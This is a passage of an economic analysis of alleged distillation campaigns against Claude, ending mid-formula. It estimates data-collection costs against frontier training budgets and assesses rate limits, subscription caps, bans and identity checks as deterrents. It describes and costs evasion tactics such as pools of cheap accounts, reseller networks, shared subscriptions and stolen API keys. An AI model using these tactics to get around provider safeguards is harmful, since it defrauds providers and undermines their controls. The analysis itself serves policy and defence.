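The exchange counts include a lot of work other than writing examples for a student model to copy. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Interconnects doubts that this was a large live training run, because the access was spread over too many accounts, and says a small team was probably experimenting. It also says that 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect at most on DeepSeek's next model.

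Zhipu is the clearest case of a company using Claude to process data. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, and says the company used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude judge answers, filter training data, and write tasks and tests, according to Anthropic. When Zhipu later collected answers on computer security from another American company's model, it allegedly used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

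Cleaning adds to the cost of collecting data without adding examples. Suppose Claude writes a 5,000-token answer and a second request has it read and rewrite the whole answer. At Opus prices, the original costs 12.5 cents and the rewrite costs 15 cents, so each finished example costs more than twice as much as the answer alone. Three million rewrites would cost $450,000. Grading costs less, at about 6 cents for a request that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500.

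In other exchanges, the companies used Claude for ordinary engineering. Anthropic says that Alibaba used it to help build its systems for developing models, and that SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for internal software development. This work may well help a company build a better model, but its cost belongs with the cost of engineers, since a company would need some tool for it even if it collected no training data.

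None of the accusers says what fraction of the traffic ended up in a training set. If it was a tenth, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have produced 15 million examples, still more than the 2 to 10 million assumed earlier for broad agent training. The total would still be $14 million at list price, but each example would have cost 90 cents instead of 9. Anthropic says its own experiments got large gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a careful buyer could have spent less. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges its experiments used.

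## How the cost compares with a frontier training run

A $100,000 data collection costs about 1/14,000 of what Anthropic probably spends in a year on the training runs that produce its released models, but at least ten times as much as making similar data with an open-weight model.

The cost of collecting the data is usually compared with the cost of the teacher model's final training run, which leaves out most of what the developer spent. The developer's whole research computing budget also covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, so it better reflects the cost of finding out what works. A company deciding whether to buy a rival's answers needs to compare their price with that of its next best source of the same data.

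### What the leading companies spend

The best breakdown of research computing costs is still Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind models such as GPT-4.5. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), also from Epoch AI, gives similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

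MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on a video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%. All these percentages are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

No one has published such a breakdown for 2025 or 2026. The newer figures mostly combine research with the cost of serving customers:

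| Company and period | Spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | Research computing, including $500 million for final runs |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Nearly $17 billion | Payments to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $50 billion | Computing commitments for all purposes |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | Computing for all purposes |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | Computing and infrastructure for all purposes |
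| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Research computing, including about $32 million for final runs |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Research computing, including about $27 million for final runs |

OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It cites leaked accounts showing total costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. The 2026 commitment comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 figure is an Epoch AI estimate that Awesome Capital reposted in *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026).

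For 2026, Anthropic's own accounts are available in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That includes $5 billion of short-term commitments at prices well above those in Anthropic's long contracts, so its spending grew faster than the amount of computing it bought.

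Estimating the cost of final runs from these totals takes two assumptions. If a company spends $C$ on computing, a share $r$ of it on research, and a share $f$ of the research on final runs, then

$$F = C \times r \times f$$

If Anthropic's fourth quarter costs the same as its third, its computing spending for 2026, $C$, is about $29 billion. If half of that goes to research ($r$) and a tenth of the research computing goes to final runs ($f$), research computing comes to about $14 billion and final runs to $1.4 billion. The value of $f$ is based on OpenAI in 2024. The value of $r$ is a guess, and $r$ has probably been falling. Parekh (2026) shows in *AI* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. If serving customers cost no more than they paid, at least 60% of the early 2025 computing had some other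 purpose. The 2026 figures don't give a minimum, because revenue was more than enough to cover all the computing.

If $r$ is between a third and two thirds, and $f$ is between a tenth and MiniMax's 22.6%, the final runs for a year of releases cost $1 billion to $4.3 billion in total. A single model would cost less.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3 seemed to show that a frontier model could cost a hundredth of these sums. The technical report, from December 2024, multiplies hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek published R1's costs in the same form in September 2025, when its paper on the model appeared in *Nature*:

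| Item | Hours on H800 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: extending it to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5.87 million** |

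R1 starts from V3's base model, so the often-quoted $294,000 for R1 covers only the last three items. The V3 report states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs. If final training runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole budget for the two models was between $26 million and $61 million.

The NSA, CISA and FBI object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure also omits the "true cost" of the data they say it took from American models. At list prices, that cost would have been small. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so a billion tokens cost $10,000, and DeepSeek would have had to buy 560 billion to double its figure. The agencies allege "billions of tokens" for six companies together. The objection is stronger if "true cost" means the cost of the research behind the American models, but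 buyers don't normally pay for all of a supplier's research.

Most of the teacher models also came out too late to have been a hidden cost in a figure published in December 2024. Of the twelve that the agencies list for V3 and R1, at most three (GPT-4, GPT-4o and the one they call "GPT-4 Mini") were on sale when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

DeepSeek has denied part of the charge, telling the reviewers of the *Nature* paper that R1 didn't learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained some answers written by those models, but said it hadn't deliberately added such text in the last stage of pretraining. These statements don't establish what else DeepSeek may have used in fine-tuning.

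### What the student's developer still pays for

Fine-tuning on bought answers is cheap. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so for a model with $P$ active parameters that goes through $T$ tokens $k$ times, the cost is

$$\frac{6\,P\,T\,k}{\text{chip speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per hour}$$

Fine-tuning a student of R1's size, with 37 billion active parameters, on three passes through the general reasoning set of 4 billion tokens would take about 3,000 chip-hours and cost $6,000. This assumes that an H800 costs $2 an hour and runs at 25% of its top speed, which Denain and Wu put at 989 trillion calculations a second. They assume 15% to 35% of top speed and $1.50 to $3 an hour, which gives a range of $3,000 to $15,000. A single pass through 100 billion tokens, the largest size considered for agents, would cost about $50,000.

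Reinforcement learning costs more, partly because it uses the chips less efficiently. R1-Zero and R1 together cost $284,000. That figure dates from when companies did far less reinforcement learning, and no leading laboratory has published a newer one.

Staff cost more than either. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn between $100,000 and $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff cost in the table is for an assumed team of 100 at $150,000 each.

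| Item | With a downloaded base model | With its own base model, at V3's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | $0 | $5.6 million |
| Bought answers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fine-tuning | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, at R1's scale | $284,000 | $284,000 |
| Staff for a year | $15 million | $15 million |
| **Total** | **$15.4 million** | **$21 million** |

The bought answers are less than 1% of either total, and neither total includes experiments, which are the largest expense at the companies that have disclosed their finances. Research computing made up 58% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025, according to the breakdown that Awesome Capital reposted. Buying $100,000 of answers would equal 0.05% of Z.ai's yearly spending on research computing and 0.07% of MiniMax's. The 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, at an estimated $1.2 million to $3.3 million,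 would equal 1% to 2% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing.

### The next best source of the same data

R1's cost table lists $10,000 of chip time for making the model's fine-tuning set, which has about 800,000 examples, so each cost DeepSeek about 1.25 cents. Buying the same number from Claude Opus 4.8 at list price would have cost $100,000, or 12.5 cents each. Neither price includes the prompts. DeepSeek could make its examples so cheaply because it already had a model good enough to write them. Everyone else has had access to such a model since DeepSeek released R1's weights.

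DeepSeek's serving records point to an even lower cost. In early 2025, it published figures for one day of running V3 and R1 for its customers. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, using an average of 1,814 chips that would have cost $87,072 to rent. Attributing the whole expense to output puts the cost of 4 billion tokens at about $2,000. An imitator with fewer chips and less practice would spend more per token, but it could spend five times as much and still match the $10,000.

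If the assumptions behind the $14 million estimate are right, the exchanges in Alibaba's alleged campaign, the largest, contained 1.5 trillion tokens. Based on the same records, DeepSeek's system, which handled nearly the same mix of input and output, would have processed that many tokens in two days for about $170,000.

That comparison overstates the advantage of the open-weight route, because R1 is far weaker than Opus as a coding agent. Kimi K3 is a closer substitute, and at its published prices the same exchanges would cost about $8 million. Opus is worth its higher price only if its answers are at least 1.7 times as useful per exchange as Kimi K3's, which seems plausible for hard coding tasks but doubtful for school mathematics.

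The other source is human experts. If a specialist at $50 an hour needs two hours to write out a full solution, 800,000 solutions cost $80 million. A Chinese company may not be able to buy them at all. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, says that China has no developed industry selling expert-written data to AI companies. One team there had tried local vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the time. A company in that position can use a rival's model to get the kind of data that American laboratories pay suppliers millions of dollars for.

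### The ratios

The next table compares the $100,000 harvest and the $14 million campaign with each reference cost. The open-weight row uses DeepSeek's own costs for R1 and V3.

| Compared with | Its cost | $100,000 harvest | $14 million campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final runs, 2024 | $500 million | 0.02% | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's final runs, 2026 (estimate) | $1.4 billion | 0.007% | 1% |
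| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.002% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's research computing, 2026 (estimate) | $14 billion | 0.0007% | 0.1% |
| Same amount of text from an open-weight teacher | $2,000–10,000 for the harvest, $170,000 for the campaign | 10 to 50 times | About 80 times |

The campaign's cost is uncertain, but even the highest estimate for Alibaba, $46 million, would be only 9% of the cost of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 and about 3% of the cost of Anthropic's in 2026. Even at the reseller discounts that Uren reports, the campaign would have cost 8 to 24 times as much as running an R1-class model.

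An imitator that spends 1% of what Anthropic spends on final training runs gets text for that money, not Anthropic's model. It still has to pay for everything in the student model's budget. Whether the text is a good deal depends on how much further it makes that budget go.

### How much computing the answers save

Suppose a company has a research budget $B$, and a harvest costing $H$ lets it achieve what would otherwise have taken $sB$. The harvest pays for itself if

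$$s > 1 + \frac{H}{B}$$

For a company that spends $141 million on research computing, as MiniMax did, a $14 million data-collection campaign breaks even if its benefit is worth 10% of that spending, and a $100,000 campaign breaks even at less than 0.1%.

Epoch AI guesses that the real gain is several-fold but less than tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's answers, the models reached GPQA scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining. Their MATH scores would have taken hundreds of times as much or more. Epoch AI distrusts a result that varies so much between tests, and looks for cases in which a model kept up across many of them.

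Olmo 3, which was trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. The computing needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Olmo 3 used about a sixth as much. Because distillation was only one part of its recipe, Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as an upper bound. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. That comparison is harder to convert into a saving, because a small model is cheaper to run as well as to train, and voters' preferences are a poor measure of performance on hard problems.

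In a more direct test, DeepSeek trained a 32B Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same model scored 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on R1's answers instead.

Even a several-fold gain from distillation may not be enough to catch up. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A threefold gain would shrink a tenfold gap to about 3.3-fold, and a sixfold gain would shrink it to about 1.7-fold. The leaders can also distill their own best models, using the models' reasoning and token probabilities, so distillation narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders. The leaders can also keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to chosen customers.

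The gap can also reopen quickly. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year (You 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If a follower's budget stayed flat while its rival's grew at that rate, the follower would lose a threefold gain in under ten months and a sixfold gain in about fifteen. Some of Anthropic's added spending goes to serving customers rather than training models, so the gains would probably last longer.

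Companies that follow a frontier lab can save in ways other than distillation, so it is easy to overstate how much distillation saves them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computation used to train OpenAI's o1, although Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative. If DeepSeek's denial that it distilled OpenAI's models is true, most of that saving came from knowing the approach worked and from better engineering.

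Denain and Wu looked for the saving in company accounts. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its research computing. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, fits the prediction, and Anthropic had accused MiniMax of the largest of the three campaigns it reported in February. Z.ai's share, 12.3%, doesn't fit. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, but it is probably weaker than that. MiniMax's share is ordinary if the video models are left out, and the US agencies date its distillation to late 2025, when the accounts used in the estimate had ended or were about to end. Anthropic's main allegations against Z.ai concern the summer of 2026, a year after Z.ai's accounts end.

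### Is distillation the core of the strategy?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of how the six accused companies develop models, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is poor evidence for this because the data is so cheap. A company will buy a lot of data for 1% or 2% of what it spends on research computing, even if it expects only a modest benefit, and the break-even calculation above shows that the purchase would be worthwhile.

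Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. A few years ago, before laboratories scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning provided most of the improvement over the base model, so good answers to copy were more valuable. He expects the trend to continue as open-weight models get stronger. Many laboratories now also train several specialist models of their own and distill those into the final one, which makes it even harder to trace an ability back to a rival's text. His doubts about DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude for reinforcement learning were fair given the small February count, but the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September are harder to dismiss.

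The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert says the timeline makes it likely that Fable had no impact. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 about five weeks later, in mid-July. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune on them, since the fine-tuning priced above would take 1,000 chips about three hours. It leaves little time for the filtering, testing and reinforcement learning that usually follow. Some Fable data may well have gone into K3, but it is unlikely to explain much of what K3 can do.

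DeepSeek's experiments suggest that a company with a small model may depend on a teacher for its reasoning ability, while one with a frontier-size base model can get much of it from its own training, at least in mathematics, where a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero, whose base model is much larger than the 32B model, from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, at a cost of $202,000. The 32B model reached about that score only by training on R1's answers. There is no comparable public test for long coding or office tasks, which Anthropic says most of the alleged campaigns targeted.

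Cutting off access would be the clearest test. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It argues that they distill because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other businesses. Anthropic has since accused two such companies, Alibaba and Xiaomi, and attributes by far the most exchanges to Alibaba. Either their own data is less useful for training agents than Interconnected assumes, or Claude's answers are cheap enough to be worth buying anyway.

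## Whether rate limits, pricing tiers and usage caps raise the cost enough

Published usage limits do little to raise the cost of collecting answers from a rival's model. They slow collection or force the buyer to use more accounts, but the price per token stays the same. The accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic reported probably used less than 1% of what its per-minute limits now allow. Making each account more expensive, or shutting it down sooner, raises the cost more. A large enough general price increase would also work, but other customers would pay nearly all of it.

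### The published limits

A rate limit is the maximum number of requests or tokens an account may use per minute. Providers also cap each account's spending and sort accounts into usage tiers, with higher limits for customers who have spent more or have a longer history. The table draws on the *Rate limits* documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on the tiers of Google Cloud, which sells the Gemini models to businesses. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures date from late November 2026, and Google's from September and October.

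| Provider and tier | How a customer qualifies | Spending cap | Limit for leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | Automatic, from usage history | $500 a month | Opus 5.5: 400,000 output tokens a minute; Fable: 100,000 |
| Anthropic, Build | Same | $1,000 a month | Opus 5.5: 1 million; Fable: 300,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | Same | $200,000 a month | Opus 5.5: 2 million; Fable: 800,000 |
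| OpenAI, Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 a month | Astra: 1 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI, Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 a month | Astra: 4 million |
| OpenAI, Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 a month | Astra: 40 million |
| Gemini API, Tier 1 | Billing account | $250 | $10 per ten minutes |
| Gemini API, Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days | $2,000 | $50 per ten minutes |
| Gemini API, Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days | $20,000 to over $100,000 | $200 per ten minutes |
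| Google Cloud, Tier 1 | $10–250 spent in 30 days | – | Pro and Argon models: 500,000 tokens a minute |
| Google Cloud, Tier 4 | Over $50,000 spent in 30 days | – | Pro and Argon models: 10 million |

Anthropic's input limits are separate from its output limits and five times as high. The Gemini API limits some accounts' spending in dollars, which also limits how many tokens they can use. At $20 per million output tokens, a limit of $10 per ten minutes allows 50,000 tokens a minute, and a limit of $200 allows a million a minute. Google Cloud serves traffic above its stated figures when it has spare capacity.

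Moving up a tier costs little. An OpenAI customer reaches the top tier with $500 of credit, which also pays for tokens, so a buyer planning to spend $160,000 loses nothing. Google makes new customers wait up to 30 days. Anthropic doesn't let customers pay to move up, according to its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, and it may start new organizations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits than those in the table.

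Large customers can negotiate looser limits. Anthropic has a Custom tier without a monthly cap, and OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers enterprises capacity beyond their rate limits.

### How long a collection takes

If a company wants $T$ tokens and has $a$ accounts, each limited to $r$ tokens a minute, the collection takes

$$\text{days} = \frac{T}{r \times 1440 \times a}$$

The second limit is the monthly spending cap. With a cap of $K$, a bill of $H$ takes $H/K$ account-months, where one account-month is one account used for one month. The next table shows both results for the general reasoning set of 4 billion tokens and the largest agent set of 100 billion. The figures are for one account running day and night, with every token charged as output at the standard price.

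| Teacher and tier | Time at the rate limit: 4 billion | 100 billion | Account-months under the cap: 4 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Start | 7 days | 174 days | 160 | 4,000 |
| Opus 5.5, Scale | 1.4 days | 35 days | 0.4 | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Build | 2.8 days | 69 days | 320 | 8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Grow | 1.7 hours | 1.7 days | 0.8 | 20 |
| Google Cloud, Tier 1 | 5.6 days | 139 days | – | – |
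| Google Cloud, Tier 4 | 6.7 hours | 7 days | – | – |

At the entry tiers, the spending cap restricts data collection far more than the rate limit does. A customer using Opus 5.5 at full speed in the Start tier would reach the $500 monthly cap in about an hour and then have to wait for the next month. Collecting the general reasoning set would take 160 such accounts for a month, or one account for 13 years. In the top tier, a single account could collect it in a day and a half.

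None of this changes the price per token. OpenAI sets its prices by model and by how quickly the customer needs the answer, and a customer in the lowest tier pays the same as one in the highest. Collecting the general reasoning set with Opus 5.5 costs $80,000 in tokens whether the buyer uses one account or 160.

Batch processing halves both the bill and the number of account-months. It has separate limits, but they are high enough for this purpose. Google counts only the input tokens waiting in the queue, and its Tier 2 limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 500 million. At 200 tokens each, all 800,000 questions in the general reasoning set total 160 million tokens.

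The number of agent sessions a rate limit allows depends on how the provider counts repeated input. Anthropic does not count text read from the cache toward its rate limits. The 50-step Fable session priced earlier sends almost 3 million tokens, but only 108,000 of them are new, and the model writes 25,000. A customer in the top tier could therefore run 32 such sessions a minute, and at that rate would reach the $200,000 cap in 39 hours. If OpenAI counts repeated input in full, its limit of 40 million tokens a minute allows only 13 such sessions a minute, even though the limit is nominally much higher than Anthropic's.

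OpenAI also advises customers who send at least a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute takes a little over two hours.

### The reported accounts stayed far below the limits

Anthropic's counts of exchanges and accounts give a rough measure of how hard each account worked.

| Traffic, as Anthropic reports it | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
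|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 667 | – |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests over ten days | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces over ten days | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 270 | 13 |

The figure for Zhipu comes from dividing the 770,609 exchanges that Anthropic counted in one part of the operation by 273 accounts. If those accounts also handled the rest of Zhipu's 3 million exchanges in those ten days, they averaged about 1,100 a day each.

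Even at its peak, Alibaba's traffic averaged only 0.6 exchanges per account per minute. Anthropic's Start tier now allows 1,000 requests a minute to the Opus 4 models, which Alibaba allegedly targeted. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, 8,000 of them input, each account would have received about 1,200 output tokens a minute, or 0.3% of the tier's output limit. Sending a whole day's traffic in one hour would have raised that to 7%. Anthropic may have set lower limits at the time, but even limits a tenth as high would have allowed this traffic.

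The February accounts were used even less, averaging 667 exchanges each. On the same assumptions, that is 1.3 million output tokens, which the Start tier allows in less than four minutes. These figures are averages, so a few accounts may have been used much more heavily while others were idle.

Whether a monthly cap would stop an account depends on its tier. At the earlier estimate of 9 cents an exchange, an account running at Alibaba's peak rate would spend $77 a day and reach the Start tier's $500 cap within a week. In the Scale tier, the same account would use about 1% of the cap each month. Anthropic doesn't say which tiers the accounts were in, or how many were subscriptions, to which API limits don't apply.

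So the rate limits don't explain why the traffic was spread across so many accounts. The buyers may have wanted each account to look ordinary, or Anthropic may have banned many accounts early. Resellers also open accounts for their own reasons, such as collecting free credits.

### Subscriptions can undercut the list price

A flat-rate subscription charges the same monthly fee for any amount of use up to a cap. Claude's Max plan has a five-hour limit, a weekly limit and a separate weekly limit for Fable, according to Anthropic. Providers can afford generous caps because most subscribers don't reach them. But a customer who uses the whole allowance every week pays far less than the same usage would cost through the API.

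In *What a Claude Max weekly limit is actually worth (in API dollars)*, software developer Dobrushskiy estimated the subscription discount by tracking 80 automated coding tasks and comparing what each would have cost through the API with how much of the weekly allowance it used. Botfarm's *The True Price of a Claude Max Weekly Limit (in API Dollars)* describes the method. At API prices, a week's allowance was worth about $523 on the $100-a-month plan and $1,100 on the $200 plan.

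If the monthly fee is $F$, the weekly cap is worth $V$ at list price and the subscriber uses a share $x$ of it, then over four weeks each dollar's worth of API use costs

$$\frac{F}{4\,V\,x}$$

On the $100 plan, a subscriber who uses everything pays 4.8 cents on the dollar, a discount of 95%. One who uses about 5% of the allowance pays the API price. The size of the cap sets the size of the discount:

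| Weekly cap, at API prices | Cost per dollar of API use | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| $785 (50% higher) | 3.2 cents | 97% |
| $523 (as measured) | 4.8 cents | 95% |
| $262 | 9.6 cents | 90% |
| $100 | 25 cents | 75% |
| $25 | $1 | None |

The first row describes a real case. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes a 50% increase in the weekly limit for the company's coding agent from 13 May to 31 August. The largest alleged campaigns took place in the same months, though Anthropic doesn't say how much of that traffic came through subscriptions.

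Alibaba's peak traffic works out at $77 per account per day, assuming each exchange cost 9 cents. This is close to a subscription cap of $523 a week, or $75 a day, which is consistent with heavy use of subscriptions. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the true cost of an exchange might be a third of the assumed figure or three times as much.

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the Chinese companies saved money on collecting training data by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies single out StepFun for using pools of employee accounts. If developers shared the subscriptions, they may have used much of the allowance for ordinary programming instead of collecting training data.

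Subscriptions could also explain much of the discount of up to 90% that, according to Uren, resellers offer. A reseller charging a tenth of the official price would cover the cost of a $100 plan once its customers had used about half the allowance. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, some resellers split a subscription across dozens of users.

The general reasoning set would cost $80,000 through the Opus 5.5 API, or $40,000 with the batch discount. If a subscriber could spend the whole allowance of the $100 plan on answers for training, the same set would take 38 account-months and cost $3,800. A provider that wants to raise the cost for imitators therefore has more to gain from tightening its subscription caps than from raising its API prices. Halving the cap on the $100 plan would double the subscription cost of the data, but it would also halve the allowance of every developer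 who uses the plan fully. The separate weekly limit for Fable restricts only the strongest model.

### What a banned account costs

An account that costs $A$ and lasts for $n$ exchanges before the provider bans it adds $A/n$ to the price of each exchange. A $20 account that lasts 667 exchanges, the average in the February report, adds 3 cents. By zeetwii's estimate of 8,000 output tokens at $25 per million, the tokens for each exchange cost 20 cents, so the account raises the price by 15%. An account would have to cost $133 to double the price. If the tokens cost 9 cents per exchange, a $20 account adds a third and a $60 account doubles the price.

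The $20 is an assumption. ASIS International quotes a committee report that says vendors openly sell resold accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, but it gives no price. Resale prices for exchanges suggest an upper limit on what accounts cost. If a reseller sells a 20-cent exchange for 2 cents and makes a profit, its accounts must cost less than 2 cents per exchange, or about $13 for 667 exchanges. A reseller that delivers a cheaper model than it advertises could pay more.

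Identity checks make accounts more expensive. Suppose a buyer has to pay $I$ for an identity that might pass, only a share $q$ of the accounts do pass, and the buyer loses its money on the rest. A working account then costs

$$\frac{A + I}{q}$$

A $20 account and an assumed $50 for the identity come to $70 per attempt, so at a pass rate of one half, each account that passes costs $140. The table shows the combined effect of this cost and earlier bans.

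| Cost of a working account | Exchanges before the ban | Added to a 20-cent exchange | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 15,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.7% |
| $20 | 667 | 3 cents | 15% |
| $20 | 100 | 20 cents | 100% |
| $140 | 667 | 21 cents | 105% |
| $140 | 333 | 42 cents | 210% |
| $140 | 100 | $1.40 | 700% |

Halving an account's life raises the cost of collecting data as much as doubling its price, so the effects of shorter account lives and higher prices multiply. Anthropic can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only accounts that show these signs limits the burden on other customers, but an account can keep collecting answers until Anthropic notices them.

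Early bans raise the cost of using subscriptions most, because the buyer has paid for the month in advance. If a $100 plan lasts only one week, each dollar's worth of usage at API prices costs 19 cents, compared with 4.8 cents over a full month. If the user spreads the weekly allowance evenly and is banned after one day, the same usage costs $1.34, which is more than the API price.

The first row of the table is probably closest to Alibaba's alleged summer campaign. At 667 exchanges per account, 151 million exchanges would have taken about 226,000 accounts. Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000, and a peak of over 3,500 accounts. If Alibaba used 10,000 accounts in total, each lasted an average of about 15,000 exchanges.

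Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, and says Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Replacing 5,000 accounts at $20 each would cost $100,000, the same as the tokens for nine hours of peak traffic. Anthropic had already reported in February that one reseller network was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those it lost. These bans interrupted the traffic but probably added little to its cost.

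Someone who collects training data with a stolen API key pays nothing for the account and gets the limits of an established customer, so the usual cost estimate doesn't apply. Banning the key stops the theft but also cuts off the company that owns it.

### How far prices would have to rise

To make collecting the data cost as much as a frontier training run, a provider would have to multiply its prices by the cost of the run divided by the current cost of the collection. The last column shows what Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session with Opus 5.5, which now costs 50 cents in tokens, would cost at each multiple.

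| Collection | Training cost to match | Price multiple | Hour-long coding session |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 million campaign | $500 million (OpenAI's final runs, 2024) | 36 | $18 |
| $14 million campaign | $1.4 billion (Anthropic's final runs, 2026, estimated) | 100 | $50 |
| $100,000 reasoning set | $500 million | 5,000 | $2,500 |
| $100,000 reasoning set | $1.4 billion | 14,000 | $7,000 |

A company might still pay a model provider $18 for an hour of expert programming, but at $2,500 it would hire a person. No provider could stay in business if it raised its prices enough to stop a rival from collecting a small dataset.

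zeetwii concludes that price can't deter an imitator, because a model worth billions is a bargain even at twice the price. This is right about doubling but goes too far in claiming that the imitator would pay any price. A buyer compares Claude with other teachers as well as with a training run. At current prices, Opus is worth buying if its answers are at least 1.7 times as useful as Kimi K3's. If Opus cost twice as much, they would have to be about 3.5 times as useful. That would send some imitators to open-weight models, but ordinary customers can make the same switch, and many would need less of a push.

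Those customers would also pay almost the whole increase. TMTPost reported that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. The traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu between May and July would cost about $17.5 million at list price. If Anthropic doubled all its prices and usage stayed the same, other customers would pay about $1,000 more for each extra dollar from the accused companies. Anthropic might not collect even that dollar, since buyers who use stolen keys don't pay the list price.

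Charging heavy users more per token would not affect accounts like those in the February report, which each used between $60 and $133 worth of tokens in total. A surcharge that started low enough to affect them would also apply to any small business that uses the API regularly.

### Charging only suspicious customers

A provider could instead raise the price, or slow the service, only for accounts it suspects. How well this works depends on how often it suspects the wrong ones. If honest customers spend $R$, imitators spend $C$, and the provider flags a share $f$ of honest spending and a share $t$ of the imitators', then each dollar of surcharge on imitators comes with

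$$\frac{f\,R}{t\,C}$$

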